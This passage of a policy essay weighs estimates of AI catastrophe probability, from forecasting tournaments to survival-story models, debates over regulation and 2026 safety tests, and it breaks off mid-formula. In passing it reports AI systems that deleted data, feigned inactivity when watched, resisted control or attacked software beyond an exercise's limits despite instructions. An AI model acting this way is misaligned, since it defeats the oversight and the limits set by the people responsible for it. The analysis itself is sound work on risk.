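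Suppose one person held both of the superforecasters' estimates, a 0.225% chance of extinction overall and a 1% chance if AGI arrives by 2070. Her overall figure must be at least 1% of her probability of AGI by 2070, so she can't think AGI by then is more than 22.5% likely. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 33% for the experts' estimates. These limits are only a rough guide, because a group's medians don't have to fit together as one person's estimates do. But the limits suggest that many superforecasters gave a low figure for extinction largely because they doubted that AGI would arrive, and so far they have underestimated AI progress.

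If both groups became certain of AGI by 2070, the superforecasters would put the risk at about 1% and the experts at about 6%, narrowing the gap from a factor of nine to a factor of six. Most of the disagreement would remain, because it is about what AGI would do to people once it existed, and none of the resolved questions bears on that. Extending the period to 2200 narrows the gap further, to 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts.

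There is good reason to sharply discount all these estimates, which satisfies Gardiner's uncertainty condition. That supports the claim that no reliable probability exists, if "reliable" means good enough to choose between 0.38% and 3%. The low estimates are more clearly flawed because they relied partly on a view of AI progress that has held up poorly. An official who kept a range of probabilities, as Ellsberg proposed, would be unwise to cap it at the superforecasters' 0.38%. She has no similar evidence against the experts' 3%, but their more accurate forecasts of test scores don't confirm it.

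The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have reason to raise their estimates of extinction towards 1%, but they could still reasonably think that the experts' estimate of 6% was much too high.

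## Multiplying steps: the "AI survival stories" estimate and its critics

A single figure for the chance that AI destroys humanity reveals little about the reasoning behind it. Someone might give a low figure because they expect AI progress to stall, because they trust governments to stop it, or because they think powerful systems would be harmless. Some researchers therefore split the question into steps, estimate a probability for each, and multiply. Researchers who disagree about the result can then see which steps they disagree about.

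In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith listed six conditions that would all have to hold for AI to cause a catastrophe by 2070. The list starts with someone inventing a sufficiently capable system and ends with AI systems taking power from nearly everyone, with terrible consequences. Carlsmith's probabilities for the six conditions multiplied to about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to about 10%, as the health economist Bates recounts in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

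In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by asking how humanity might survive and how likely it is that every one of those ways will fail.

### Four ways to survive

The model has four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
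- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

A catastrophe happens only if all four fail. "AI Survival Stories" counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as catastrophes, over a few thousand years. It doesn't count a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. We therefore can't compare its results directly with the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100.

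If T, C, A and O stand for the four stories, the probability of catastrophe is

P(T fails) × P(C fails, given that T fails) × P(A fails, given that T and C fail) × P(O fails, given that T, C and A fail).

The second factor, for example, is the chance that no ban succeeds in a world where the science turns out to be feasible. Because each factor takes the earlier failures into account, the formula is correct even if the four stories affect one another. Cappelen and colleagues try several sets of inputs, each giving the chance that a story succeeds if the earlier ones fail:

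| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Catastrophe** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine about each story, but by a factor of 6,561 about catastrophe. A range of inputs also gives a wide range of results. If each story has between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, the probability of catastrophe is between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which seems to be a slip, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.316.)

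Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's inputs unreasonable because each story faces serious difficulties. Developers are putting a great deal of talent and money into AI, and AI systems may start to improve themselves. A ban would need worldwide agreement, and every country would have a reason to defect. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources and resist control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years.

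That last difficulty depends heavily on the time period considered. If oversight leaves a constant 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 5% over fifty years but 63% over a thousand. Vredenburgh points out that the result also depends on whether a government assesses one deployment of AI or all of them together.

"AI survival stories" concludes that the probability of catastrophe is at least 5%. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save us. To put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or less, she has to think that alignment or oversight would save us at least 75% of the time if neither plateau did. The paper regards this as quite a strong attitude, but a 50% chance that alignment works, and a 50% chance that oversight works if alignment fails, already give 75%. If she put each chance at about 61%, her estimate of catastrophe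 would be about 3%. The argument is convincing against someone who is nearly certain of survival, but much less so against someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 3%.

### Dividing oversight in two

The moderate optimist's inputs may appeal to someone who has no idea whether any of the stories will succeed. They follow the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal odds to possibilities when we don't know which is more likely, and which Bognar compared with Gardiner's principle. Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) shows that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

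People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, and this would work only if the AI they used was aligned. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and gives each kind half of oversight's 50%. If alignment has failed, the methods that need it are useless, so oversight has only a 25% chance of success. The probability of catastrophe becomes

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

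Grossi calls the rise from 6.25% to 9.375% an increase of roughly 33%, but it is an increase of 50%. He then separates out oversight methods that amount to banning powerful AI, since these also can't help once a ban has failed, and the result rises to about 10.4%.

We don't have to accept these figures, even if we start from indifference. The original 50% was the chance that oversight succeeds after alignment has failed, so it already excluded methods that need aligned AI. Grossi's assumptions also conflict. He supposes that AI-based oversight works if and only if alignment succeeds, so its chance of working must equal alignment's, which is 50%, but he gives it 25%.

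His underlying point is still good, and it doesn't depend on the principle of indifference. If our best methods for controlling AI rely on AI, oversight will probably fail in the cases where we need it most.

### Survival stories nobody has listed

There may be survival stories other than these four. Grossi calls not knowing all the relevant possibilities *state-space uncertainty*. Eighteenth-century engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in telephones. We may be just as bad at foreseeing how people could survive advanced AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes this problem from Knightian uncertainty, in which we can at least list the events.

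One remedy is to add a *catch-all*, which stands for every survival story nobody has thought of. If we give it a 50% chance of success when the four known stories fail, the probability of catastrophe halves from 6.25% to 3.125%. But suppose we then learn that the catch-all contains four equally possible stories, and we give each of them a 50% chance. Catastrophe then requires all eight stories to fail, and its probability drops to about 0.39%.

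Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability or a range of probabilities. Since the probability of catastrophe depends on the catch-all, he thinks we probably can't give a number or a range for catastrophe either. In his view, we can only say how likely catastrophe would be if the catch-all had some particular probability.

This doesn't show that no probability exists. Someone who gives each of four unknown stories a 50% chance of succeeding must think there is about a 94% chance that at least one will. She began by giving the whole catch-all 50%, so she has become much more confident of survival just by counting the stories in it. If she had kept the catch-all at 50%, each story would have had about a 16% chance, and the probability of catastrophe would have stayed at 3.125%. She might have good reasons to raise her estimate once she knew what the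 stories were, but knowing how many there are isn't enough reason to do so.

Indifference causes the same problem with an ordinary die. It gives a six a 50% chance if we divide the outcomes into "six" and "not six", but a one in six chance if we list all the faces. Nobody concludes from this that a six has no probability. We list the faces because the die is symmetrical and we have long experience of rolling dice. We have no comparable reason to prefer one list of survival stories, so a figure based only on indifference is unreliable. Grossi, who admits in a footnote that the principle is controversial, has a good argument that this method is unreliable, but not that the probability doesn't exist.

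His claim that we can't give a range is also too strong. An unlisted way of surviving can only lower the probability of catastrophe, so if the moderate optimist is right about the four known stories, the probability is between 0% and 6.25%, whatever the catch-all contains. Grossi objects that unknown stories may interact with known ones in ways we can't foresee. Such interactions could show that the optimist misjudged the four stories. But if her estimates are right, interactions can't raise the probability above 6.25%, because a catastrophe still requires all four to fail.

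The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar point in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. He thinks Cappelen and colleagues have neglected futures in which many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned, prevent one another from taking control. Because their method can miss ways of surviving, he treats its result as an upper bound. Carlsmith's method can miss routes to catastrophe, so it gives a lower bound, and using both methods would give a range.

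Comparing the two bounds can also reveal mistakes. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's later figure of 10% by 2070 can't also accept an upper bound of 6.25% over thousands of years, unless she thinks some of Carlsmith's catastrophes would count as survival in the other model.

Responding to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their model gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, but doubt it is much too high. They compare the model to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be odd for him to stay away for some other reason. But we know such a list is nearly complete because we have seen many people miss parties, and we have no such experience of civilisations developing superhuman AI.

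As with Sunstein's bands, a limit of 6.25% would settle some decisions and leave others open. But the limit is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and the pessimist's estimates raise it to 66%. Anyone who wants to show that AI fails the uncertainty condition would have to defend their estimates, since the formula takes them as given.

### When a precaution changes the probabilities

Grossi uses *option uncertainty* to mean not knowing what an action's consequences will be. He imagines an AI accident that alarms people and leads governments to try to ban powerful AI. Research funding dries up, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Because research has fallen behind, people are worse at overseeing the system than they would have been without the attempted ban. He suggests that something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where a backlash against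 accidents slowed the development of safer reactors.

We can include this effect in the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that every survival story starts with a 50% chance of coming true and an attempted ban raises the chance of a cultural plateau to 60%. If nothing else changes, the probability of catastrophe falls from 6.25% to 5%. But if a failed ban also lowers oversight's chance of success from 50% to 30%, the probability of catastrophe rises to 7%. The attempted ban reduces the probability of catastrophe only if oversight's chance of success stays above 37.5%.

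A safety measure can also make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Without a disaster, nobody bans further development, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Their example shows that even an apparently harmless precaution can have a hidden downside, though they don't conclude that we should stop preventing accidents.

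"AI Survival Stories" acknowledges in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe under each strategy may be more useful for choosing between them than one overall probability. A government would then need a separate estimate for each policy it was considering, and would have little evidence for any of them. This is a further reason to discount the estimates, whether they favour a ban or count against one.

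### Which average?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of the key parameters, and that researchers usually deal with this by discussing scenarios rather than explicitly modelling the probabilities. Grossi's criticism is mostly about structure. Bates largely kept Carlsmith's structure but explicitly modelled the uncertainty about the values.

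Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as fully or marginally expert. Respondents estimated the probabilities of six steps that would lead from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control system. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by multiplying one randomly chosen answer for each step. About half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

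Low results are common because a single low answer can produce one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and even a final step at 100% can't raise that. This matters most when people's answers to a step range over several orders of magnitude.

The headline result of 1.6% is a *geometric mean*, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Bates puts the ordinary average at "perhaps around 15%". If two forecasts were 0.1% and 30%, for example, their ordinary average would be about 15%, but their geometric mean would be about 1.7%.

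Most of the drop from 18.7% to the headline figure of 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean, not from the simulation. The 18.7% is the product of the average answers for each step. When a computer picks the answers to different steps independently, the ordinary average of the results should be close to that product.

If a government thinks 0.1% and 30% are equally likely to be right, its own probability of catastrophe is about 15%. A precaution that would certainly prevent the catastrophe and costs 5% of the loss is then worth taking, though a government that used the geometric mean would refuse it. Bates has good reason to emphasise the spread, because finding out whether the risk is really low or high could be extremely valuable. But until the government finds out, it can't ignore the possibility that the risk is high. Bates doesn't recommend ignoring it either, and thinks most measures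 that were cost-effective before the calculation would remain so at 1.6%.

The geometric mean is easier to defend as a method of *pooling*, or combining several people's probabilities into one. It prevents one very high forecast from dominating the result, although one forecast near zero can dominate it. But most of Bates's 5,000 artificial forecasts combine answers from people who may disagree about everything, so they aren't the opinions of 5,000 people.

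This matters if people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. The strong optimist and the pessimist in the survival-stories model give catastrophe probabilities of 0.01% and 65.61%, which average about 33%. If we drew each step's answer at random from one of the two, the average would be only 6.25%. Bates admits the method is very fragile when the steps are correlated. The survey contains a hint of correlation. When Bates asked people directly for the overall probability, their average answer was 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying their average answers for each step. Correlated answers would produce a gap in that direction, but so would mistakes in multiplying probabilities mentally.

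## The 2024 dispute over using extinction estimates in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't use estimates of AI catastrophe to make policy. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of such numbers. They don't mind if academics forecast extinction or companies consult the results, and they largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events.

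Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is partly political. You can ignore someone's odds on the Kentucky Derby, so nobody owes you an explanation for them. But a developer who wants to release an open AI model, which anyone can download and modify, can't ignore a law against it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government must be able to justify such a law to the people it burdens, and shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If the case for the law depends on a probability, the forecaster has to supply that justification.

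### Three ways to defend a number

One way to defend a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher who helped organise the 2022 tournament, thinks even very unusual political events have useful reference classes. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

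People have tried to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. They admit that forecasting AI extinction differs only in degree from forecasting a Greek exit from the euro.

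Even thousands of recorded cases may not be enough to estimate the probability of extinction reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of three in a billion over the next fifty years. But the pattern has held only across a thousandfold range in the number of deaths, and it would have to hold across a further ten-millionfold range. A slight deviation from the pattern could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

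A forecaster without a reference class might still be able to deduce a probability from a theory. The best example is asteroids, where astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones because the process is purely physical. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers have no comparable theory for AI. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a brain. That assumption is much shakier than those about asteroids, and the resulting estimate doesn't show whether people would lose control of AI.

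That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers", citing the reasons that tournament participants gave. Some imagined an AI system persuading its operators to hand over critical infrastructure. Others thought it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or that it would leave people alone because it could find resources in space. Ordinary people speculate in the same way. This criticism also applies to the survival-stories formula, which combines judgements about alignment or a ban but provides no method for making them.

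Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction are unreliable, without denying that the probability exists. They call this claim empirical, so better evidence could in theory overturn it, though they don't expect that soon.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

We could trust a forecaster who can't explain her number if her past forecasts had been accurate, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this won't work for rare events. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

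The number of forecasts needed depends on the scoring rule. It is on the order of a hundred million under the *logarithmic score*, which uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is on the order of a trillion under the *Brier score*, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

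These numbers are so large because F and G give different answers for only one event in a hundred. For those events, F's average advantage is roughly 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Across all events it is a hundred times smaller, or about 0.0001 and 0.000001. Luck affects the scores far more than this. To detect an advantage through the luck, we need a number of forecasts that grows with one divided by the square of the advantage:

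1 / 0.0001² = 100 million

1 / 0.000001² = 1 trillion

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different sets of events. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck cancels out. Then about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. About five of those 1,000 events should happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten.

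Gross overestimates are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, we have good reason to doubt those estimates, because if they were right, at least one event would happen about 95% of the time. So the essay overstates the problem when it calls the systematic overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable".

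But this doesn't help with extinction forecasts, because nobody has 300 resolved questions about events that resemble AI extinction. A forecaster who is excellent at predicting rare storms may have no special insight into superintelligence. The lack of a reference class is therefore a more serious obstacle than the arithmetic of scoring rules, and it affects people judging a forecast as much as those making it.

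Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment. Logarithmic scoring also encourages high estimates, because the penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecaster gave it zero probability. They say a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will therefore report one near the top.

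A note to the essay explains that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. As with Bates's forecasts, a government needs the ordinary average to weigh expected costs and benefits, even though a few high values can dominate it, so the incentive isn't a source of error. The suspicion about who joins the field is more troubling. However, the essay sets aside reasons for underestimation, and it favors the superforecasters' estimates over the experts'. We now know that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

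### What unreliable numbers support

A defender of narrowed precaution could accept almost everything so far and conclude that governments should guard against the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction.

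A commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The commenter also asked why a policy has to help if the risk is negligible but doesn't have to help if the risk is high.

The essay's view of the burden of evidence is a partial answer. The essay holds that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their high risk estimates, and that their opponents don't have to prove the risk is low. This is coherent because it relies on a presumption in favour of liberty, not on a rival forecast. But that presumption may not belong to developers alone, since people who would die in a catastrophe haven't agreed to the danger, and reasonable people can disagree that it is small.

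A presumption of this kind does not support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The claim is a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it needs the same sort of support that they demand from others. They promise to argue for it in a later essay.

Their test for good policies isn't neutral between estimates either. A precaution whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe always fails, however far the estimated risk exceeds the break-even probability, because it would be a waste if the risk were negligible. A policy passes only if its other benefits cover its cost, so the catastrophe gets almost no weight in the decision. People who think the risk is 5% could reasonably object to letting the lowest estimate rule out a policy.

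Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite error, basing an enormous decision on a number with little evidence behind it. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate seems to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development. They compare some of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is fair when someone counts all the people who might ever live and treats any probability above zero as decisive, but less fair when someone has evidence for 1% and counts only people now alive.

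### Tokson's case for the worst case

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) replied that governments have long regulated dangers they couldn't measure, including pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. He also thinks that if governments couldn't act on beliefs that reasonable people reject, a huge number of existing laws would be invalid. He overstates his opponents' position by describing it as ignoring catastrophic risk, since they explicitly say that governments should do something. But he is right that a rule against acting on contested beliefs would prohibit far more than AI restrictions.

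Tokson argues that when a technology brings a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify it, policymakers should follow maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He thinks that AI is a prime example and that meaningful regulation is better than waiting. He praises SB 1047, a California bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction.

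Maximin doesn't support small steps, because it compares only the worst outcome of each option. The worst outcome with SB 1047 was still extinction, perhaps caused by a developer in another state or country. The bill might have made extinction less likely, but maximin ignores likelihood. Anyone who recommends a measure because it reduces the risk of catastrophe is relying on a judgement about probabilities, even if only that one is lower than another. Maximin clearly favours only measures that remove the worst case altogether, which are much harder to find and usually much more expensive.

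Tokson also cites a recent survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave a probability of at least 10% to extinction or something equivalent. He appears to mean the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the share was between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on how the question was worded. At best, then, a narrow majority of the researchers who replied gave that answer, and only for some wordings. His case for regulation doesn't need a majority, because a risk can be nontrivial even if most experts put it at 3%.

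The second half of his reply is that the risk can be estimated after all. Human extinction by AI has no precedent, but Tokson thinks its component steps do:

- **Building a superhuman system:** AI already beats people at chess and Go, and has improved very quickly.
- **Misalignment:** one system, trained to sort data quickly, found that deleting the data was quickest. Another learned to appear inactive when researchers were watching.
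- **Extinction of the weaker species:** since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

He says we need only estimate each step and multiply.

These precedents show that each step is realistic, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely it is, because they are mostly cases in which the step occurred. To estimate a probability from the misaligned systems, we would also have to count the systems that did what their designers wanted, and then decide which of them resemble a superintelligence. We would likewise have to count the many species that have survived alongside humans. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about reference classes applies to each step, although less strongly than to extinction as a whole.

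Multiplying probabilities can also produce a badly wrong estimate. In 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won, and the likely mistake was overlooking how much surviving one stage improved his odds of surviving the next. An estimate of AI extinction could contain the same mistake unless the probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps, as in the survival-stories model.

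Tokson can hold both that the risk is uncertain enough for maximin and that we can estimate it if he uses Gardiner's condition, because an estimate may exist and still deserve a sharp discount. Sunstein's stricter condition rules this out, since it requires that nobody can assign a probability. Under Gardiner's condition, the precedents would serve only to show that the chance isn't negligible.

Ignorance alone can't show this. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Tokson's precedents are better than the friend's modesty because they are evidence about the mechanism, but people can still disagree widely about the size of the risk.

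If the multiplied estimate were reliable enough to support a figure near 10%, Tokson wouldn't need maximin, because ordinary weighing would already justify very expensive precautions. If the estimate is too unreliable for that, he can still use it to argue that uncertainty shouldn't prevent regulation. He states this more modest conclusion himself, adding that regulation could still be a mistake if its uncertain damage to innovation outweighed the uncertain harms it prevented. The qualification is sensible, but it requires the weighing that maximin was supposed to replace.

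### Keeping the numbers without trusting them

Defenders of forecasting also reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments would be worse off with words alone, because "negligible" and "serious" mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she thought there was only a 15% chance of AI doom. Narayanan and Kapoor use her remark to show that numbers confuse policymakers, since they themselves would reserve the label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have noticed that she meant something different by the word than they did.

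Assigning a probability also limits how far a person can consistently revise it later. Suppose an official puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance that an AI system will soon escape its developer's control at 1%. If a system does escape, she can't consistently raise her estimate of extinction above one in 10,000, because 1% of anything higher would exceed one in a million. If she knows that she would raise it much further, her original estimate was too low. She can discover this mistake without any record of past extinctions.

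A series of forecasts can also summarise the news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Newspapers published confident articles on both sides during those weeks, but most people agreed on what kind of news made an invasion more likely. The tournament's participants had no such agreement about AI extinction, and months of argument hardly changed their views.

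All this supports asking officials and experts for their estimates, but it doesn't show that a government should base a ban on them, which is the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, as long as the questions measure something that matters. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

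### Rules in advance and repairs afterwards

Howell starts from the same uncertainty as Tokson but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She doubts that risk management can prevent harms nobody foresaw. She thinks it probably works for older software built to exact specifications, but generative AI adapts continually and enters human institutions that nobody fully understands either. She would therefore rather prepare to compensate people who are harmed, for example through insurance.

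But insurers rely on grouping many cases, as Knight noted. A faulty medical chatbot might eventually produce enough claims to group. A catastrophe that hit everyone at once would bankrupt the insurer, and after extinction there would be no one to file a claim or pay it. The disagreement between Howell and Tokson therefore has less to do with how uncertain AI is than with whether people could repair the harm.

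A middle course is to let developers experiment where mistakes would do little damage. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. Regulators should block the technology if the loss from wrongly blocking it would be much smaller, allow it if that loss would be much larger, and otherwise wait and monitor. A *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company tests its system under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale, keeps possible losses small while everyone learns more.

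This weak form of precaution could still apply to AI even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the estimates, because it doesn't depend on probabilities being missing. Kaivanto points out that the Rio Declaration refers only to a lack of full scientific certainty, which is compatible with a very spread-out probability distribution. The sandbox helps less with the most extreme dangers, because a system that could destroy humanity might not stay inside it, or might behave well until it got out.

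### What US agencies must do without a probability

In Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) already instructs American agencies on what to do when they can't quantify a probability. The 2003 version advises them to consider waiting for better data. It also allows them to present several plausible scenarios, with any information that helps to judge which is most likely.

This approach differs from maximin and doesn't justify ignoring the danger, but the advice to look for the most likely scenario is a poor fit for catastrophes. An agency might be sure that human survival is the most likely result of AI development and still not know whether the chance of extinction is 0.01% or 20%.

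OMB replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023. In response to the draft, the legal research organisation LawAI had asked for more guidance on irreversible outcomes and on uncertainty about which model is right. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, which predates two decades of work on decisions under uncertainty and which critics had called outdated before the revision.

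One of those critics was the legal scholar Daniel Farber. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), he names runaway AI among the unprecedented dangers whose likelihood is difficult or impossible to quantify. He complains that the circular tells agencies to present scenarios but not how to build them or what to do with the results. He fears that agencies will sideline such dangers for the sake of rigour.

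In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for better methods, because it thought the figures suggested too much certainty. The *New York Times* ran a headline accusing the agency of valuing human life at zero dollars (Mondaq, *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, 2026). The agency hadn't said that, and it still planned to report the reductions in pollution. But when a rule's costs have a dollar figure and its benefits don't, readers can treat the benefits as nothing. They could treat the risk of extinction the same way if officials followed the advice to disregard the estimates.

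Farber's proposed replacement, which Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) prints in full, adapts rules that agencies already use for environmental impact statements. An agency would have to state that it can't quantify the likelihood with reasonable confidence, explain why the outcome matters to the decision, summarise the credible evidence and evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted methods. It would have to include low-probability catastrophes if the analysis had credible scientific support and wasn't "based on pure conjecture". For AI, much of the argument would be about whether the evidence meets that last requirement. Tokson's precedents might, but Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say that the forecasters' stories don't. The proposal also keeps the circular's advice about finding the most likely scenario, so it doesn't fully remove that weakness.

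Farber wants agencies to consider more exact methods as well. One is *α-maxmin*, which scores an option by a weighted average of its worst and best plausible results, with α as the weight on the worst. Suppose one model predicts that a decision will do $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. If we ignore the uncertainty within each model, the score in billions is

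10α + 1(1 − α) = 1 + 9α.

A precaution that costs $5 billion and prevents all the harm is worth taking if α is above about 44%. An official who gave the worse model a 44% probability would reach the same threshold by comparing expected harm with cost, so α works much like a probability. But an official who uses α presents it as a choice about how cautious to be. Farber likes the method partly because politicians and the public can understand that choice and argue about it. This partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification, although people who bear the cost can still ask why α should be 50% and not 10%.

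Unlike maximin, the method also counts the benefits lost by taking a precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth −100 and a complete halt to AI development is worth 0. If the best result of continuing is worth 25, the halt scores better once α exceeds 20%; if it is worth 100, α has to exceed 50%. People who expect large benefits from AI and people who expect modest ones could therefore disagree about a halt even if they were equally cautious and feared the same worst case.

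Another of Farber's suggestions, *robust decision making*, comes close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. Analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for the conditions under which a policy fails, then redesign the policy and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most plausible futures, including the bad ones, so a precaution wouldn't fail merely because it proved unnecessary in the safest future. But the method requires a model that connects the policy to the outcome. Climate scientists have such models, while analysts studying AI extinction would have to start with scenarios they had written themselves.

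## Test results and developers' risk verdicts in 2026

During 2026, researchers measured how often leading AI systems took harmful actions that nobody had requested, and some systems broke into the computers of real organisations. Analysts of AI catastrophe can now count such cases, which forecasters in 2022 could not do, instead of relying entirely on scenarios they wrote themselves. These counts could make it possible to assign a probability to catastrophe, but only if we can work out how the frequency of harmful actions relates to that probability.

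### From a test rate to a probability

In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model a security exercise in a simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the limits of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

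Even a frequentist could accept 29.2% as a probability, but it describes one kind of misbehaviour by one model in one exercise. To get from there to catastrophe, suppose people give AI agents *N* tasks. On each task there is a chance *a* that the agent attempts something seriously harmful, a chance *b* that safeguards fail to stop the attempt, and a chance *c* that an attempt nobody stops leads to catastrophe. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

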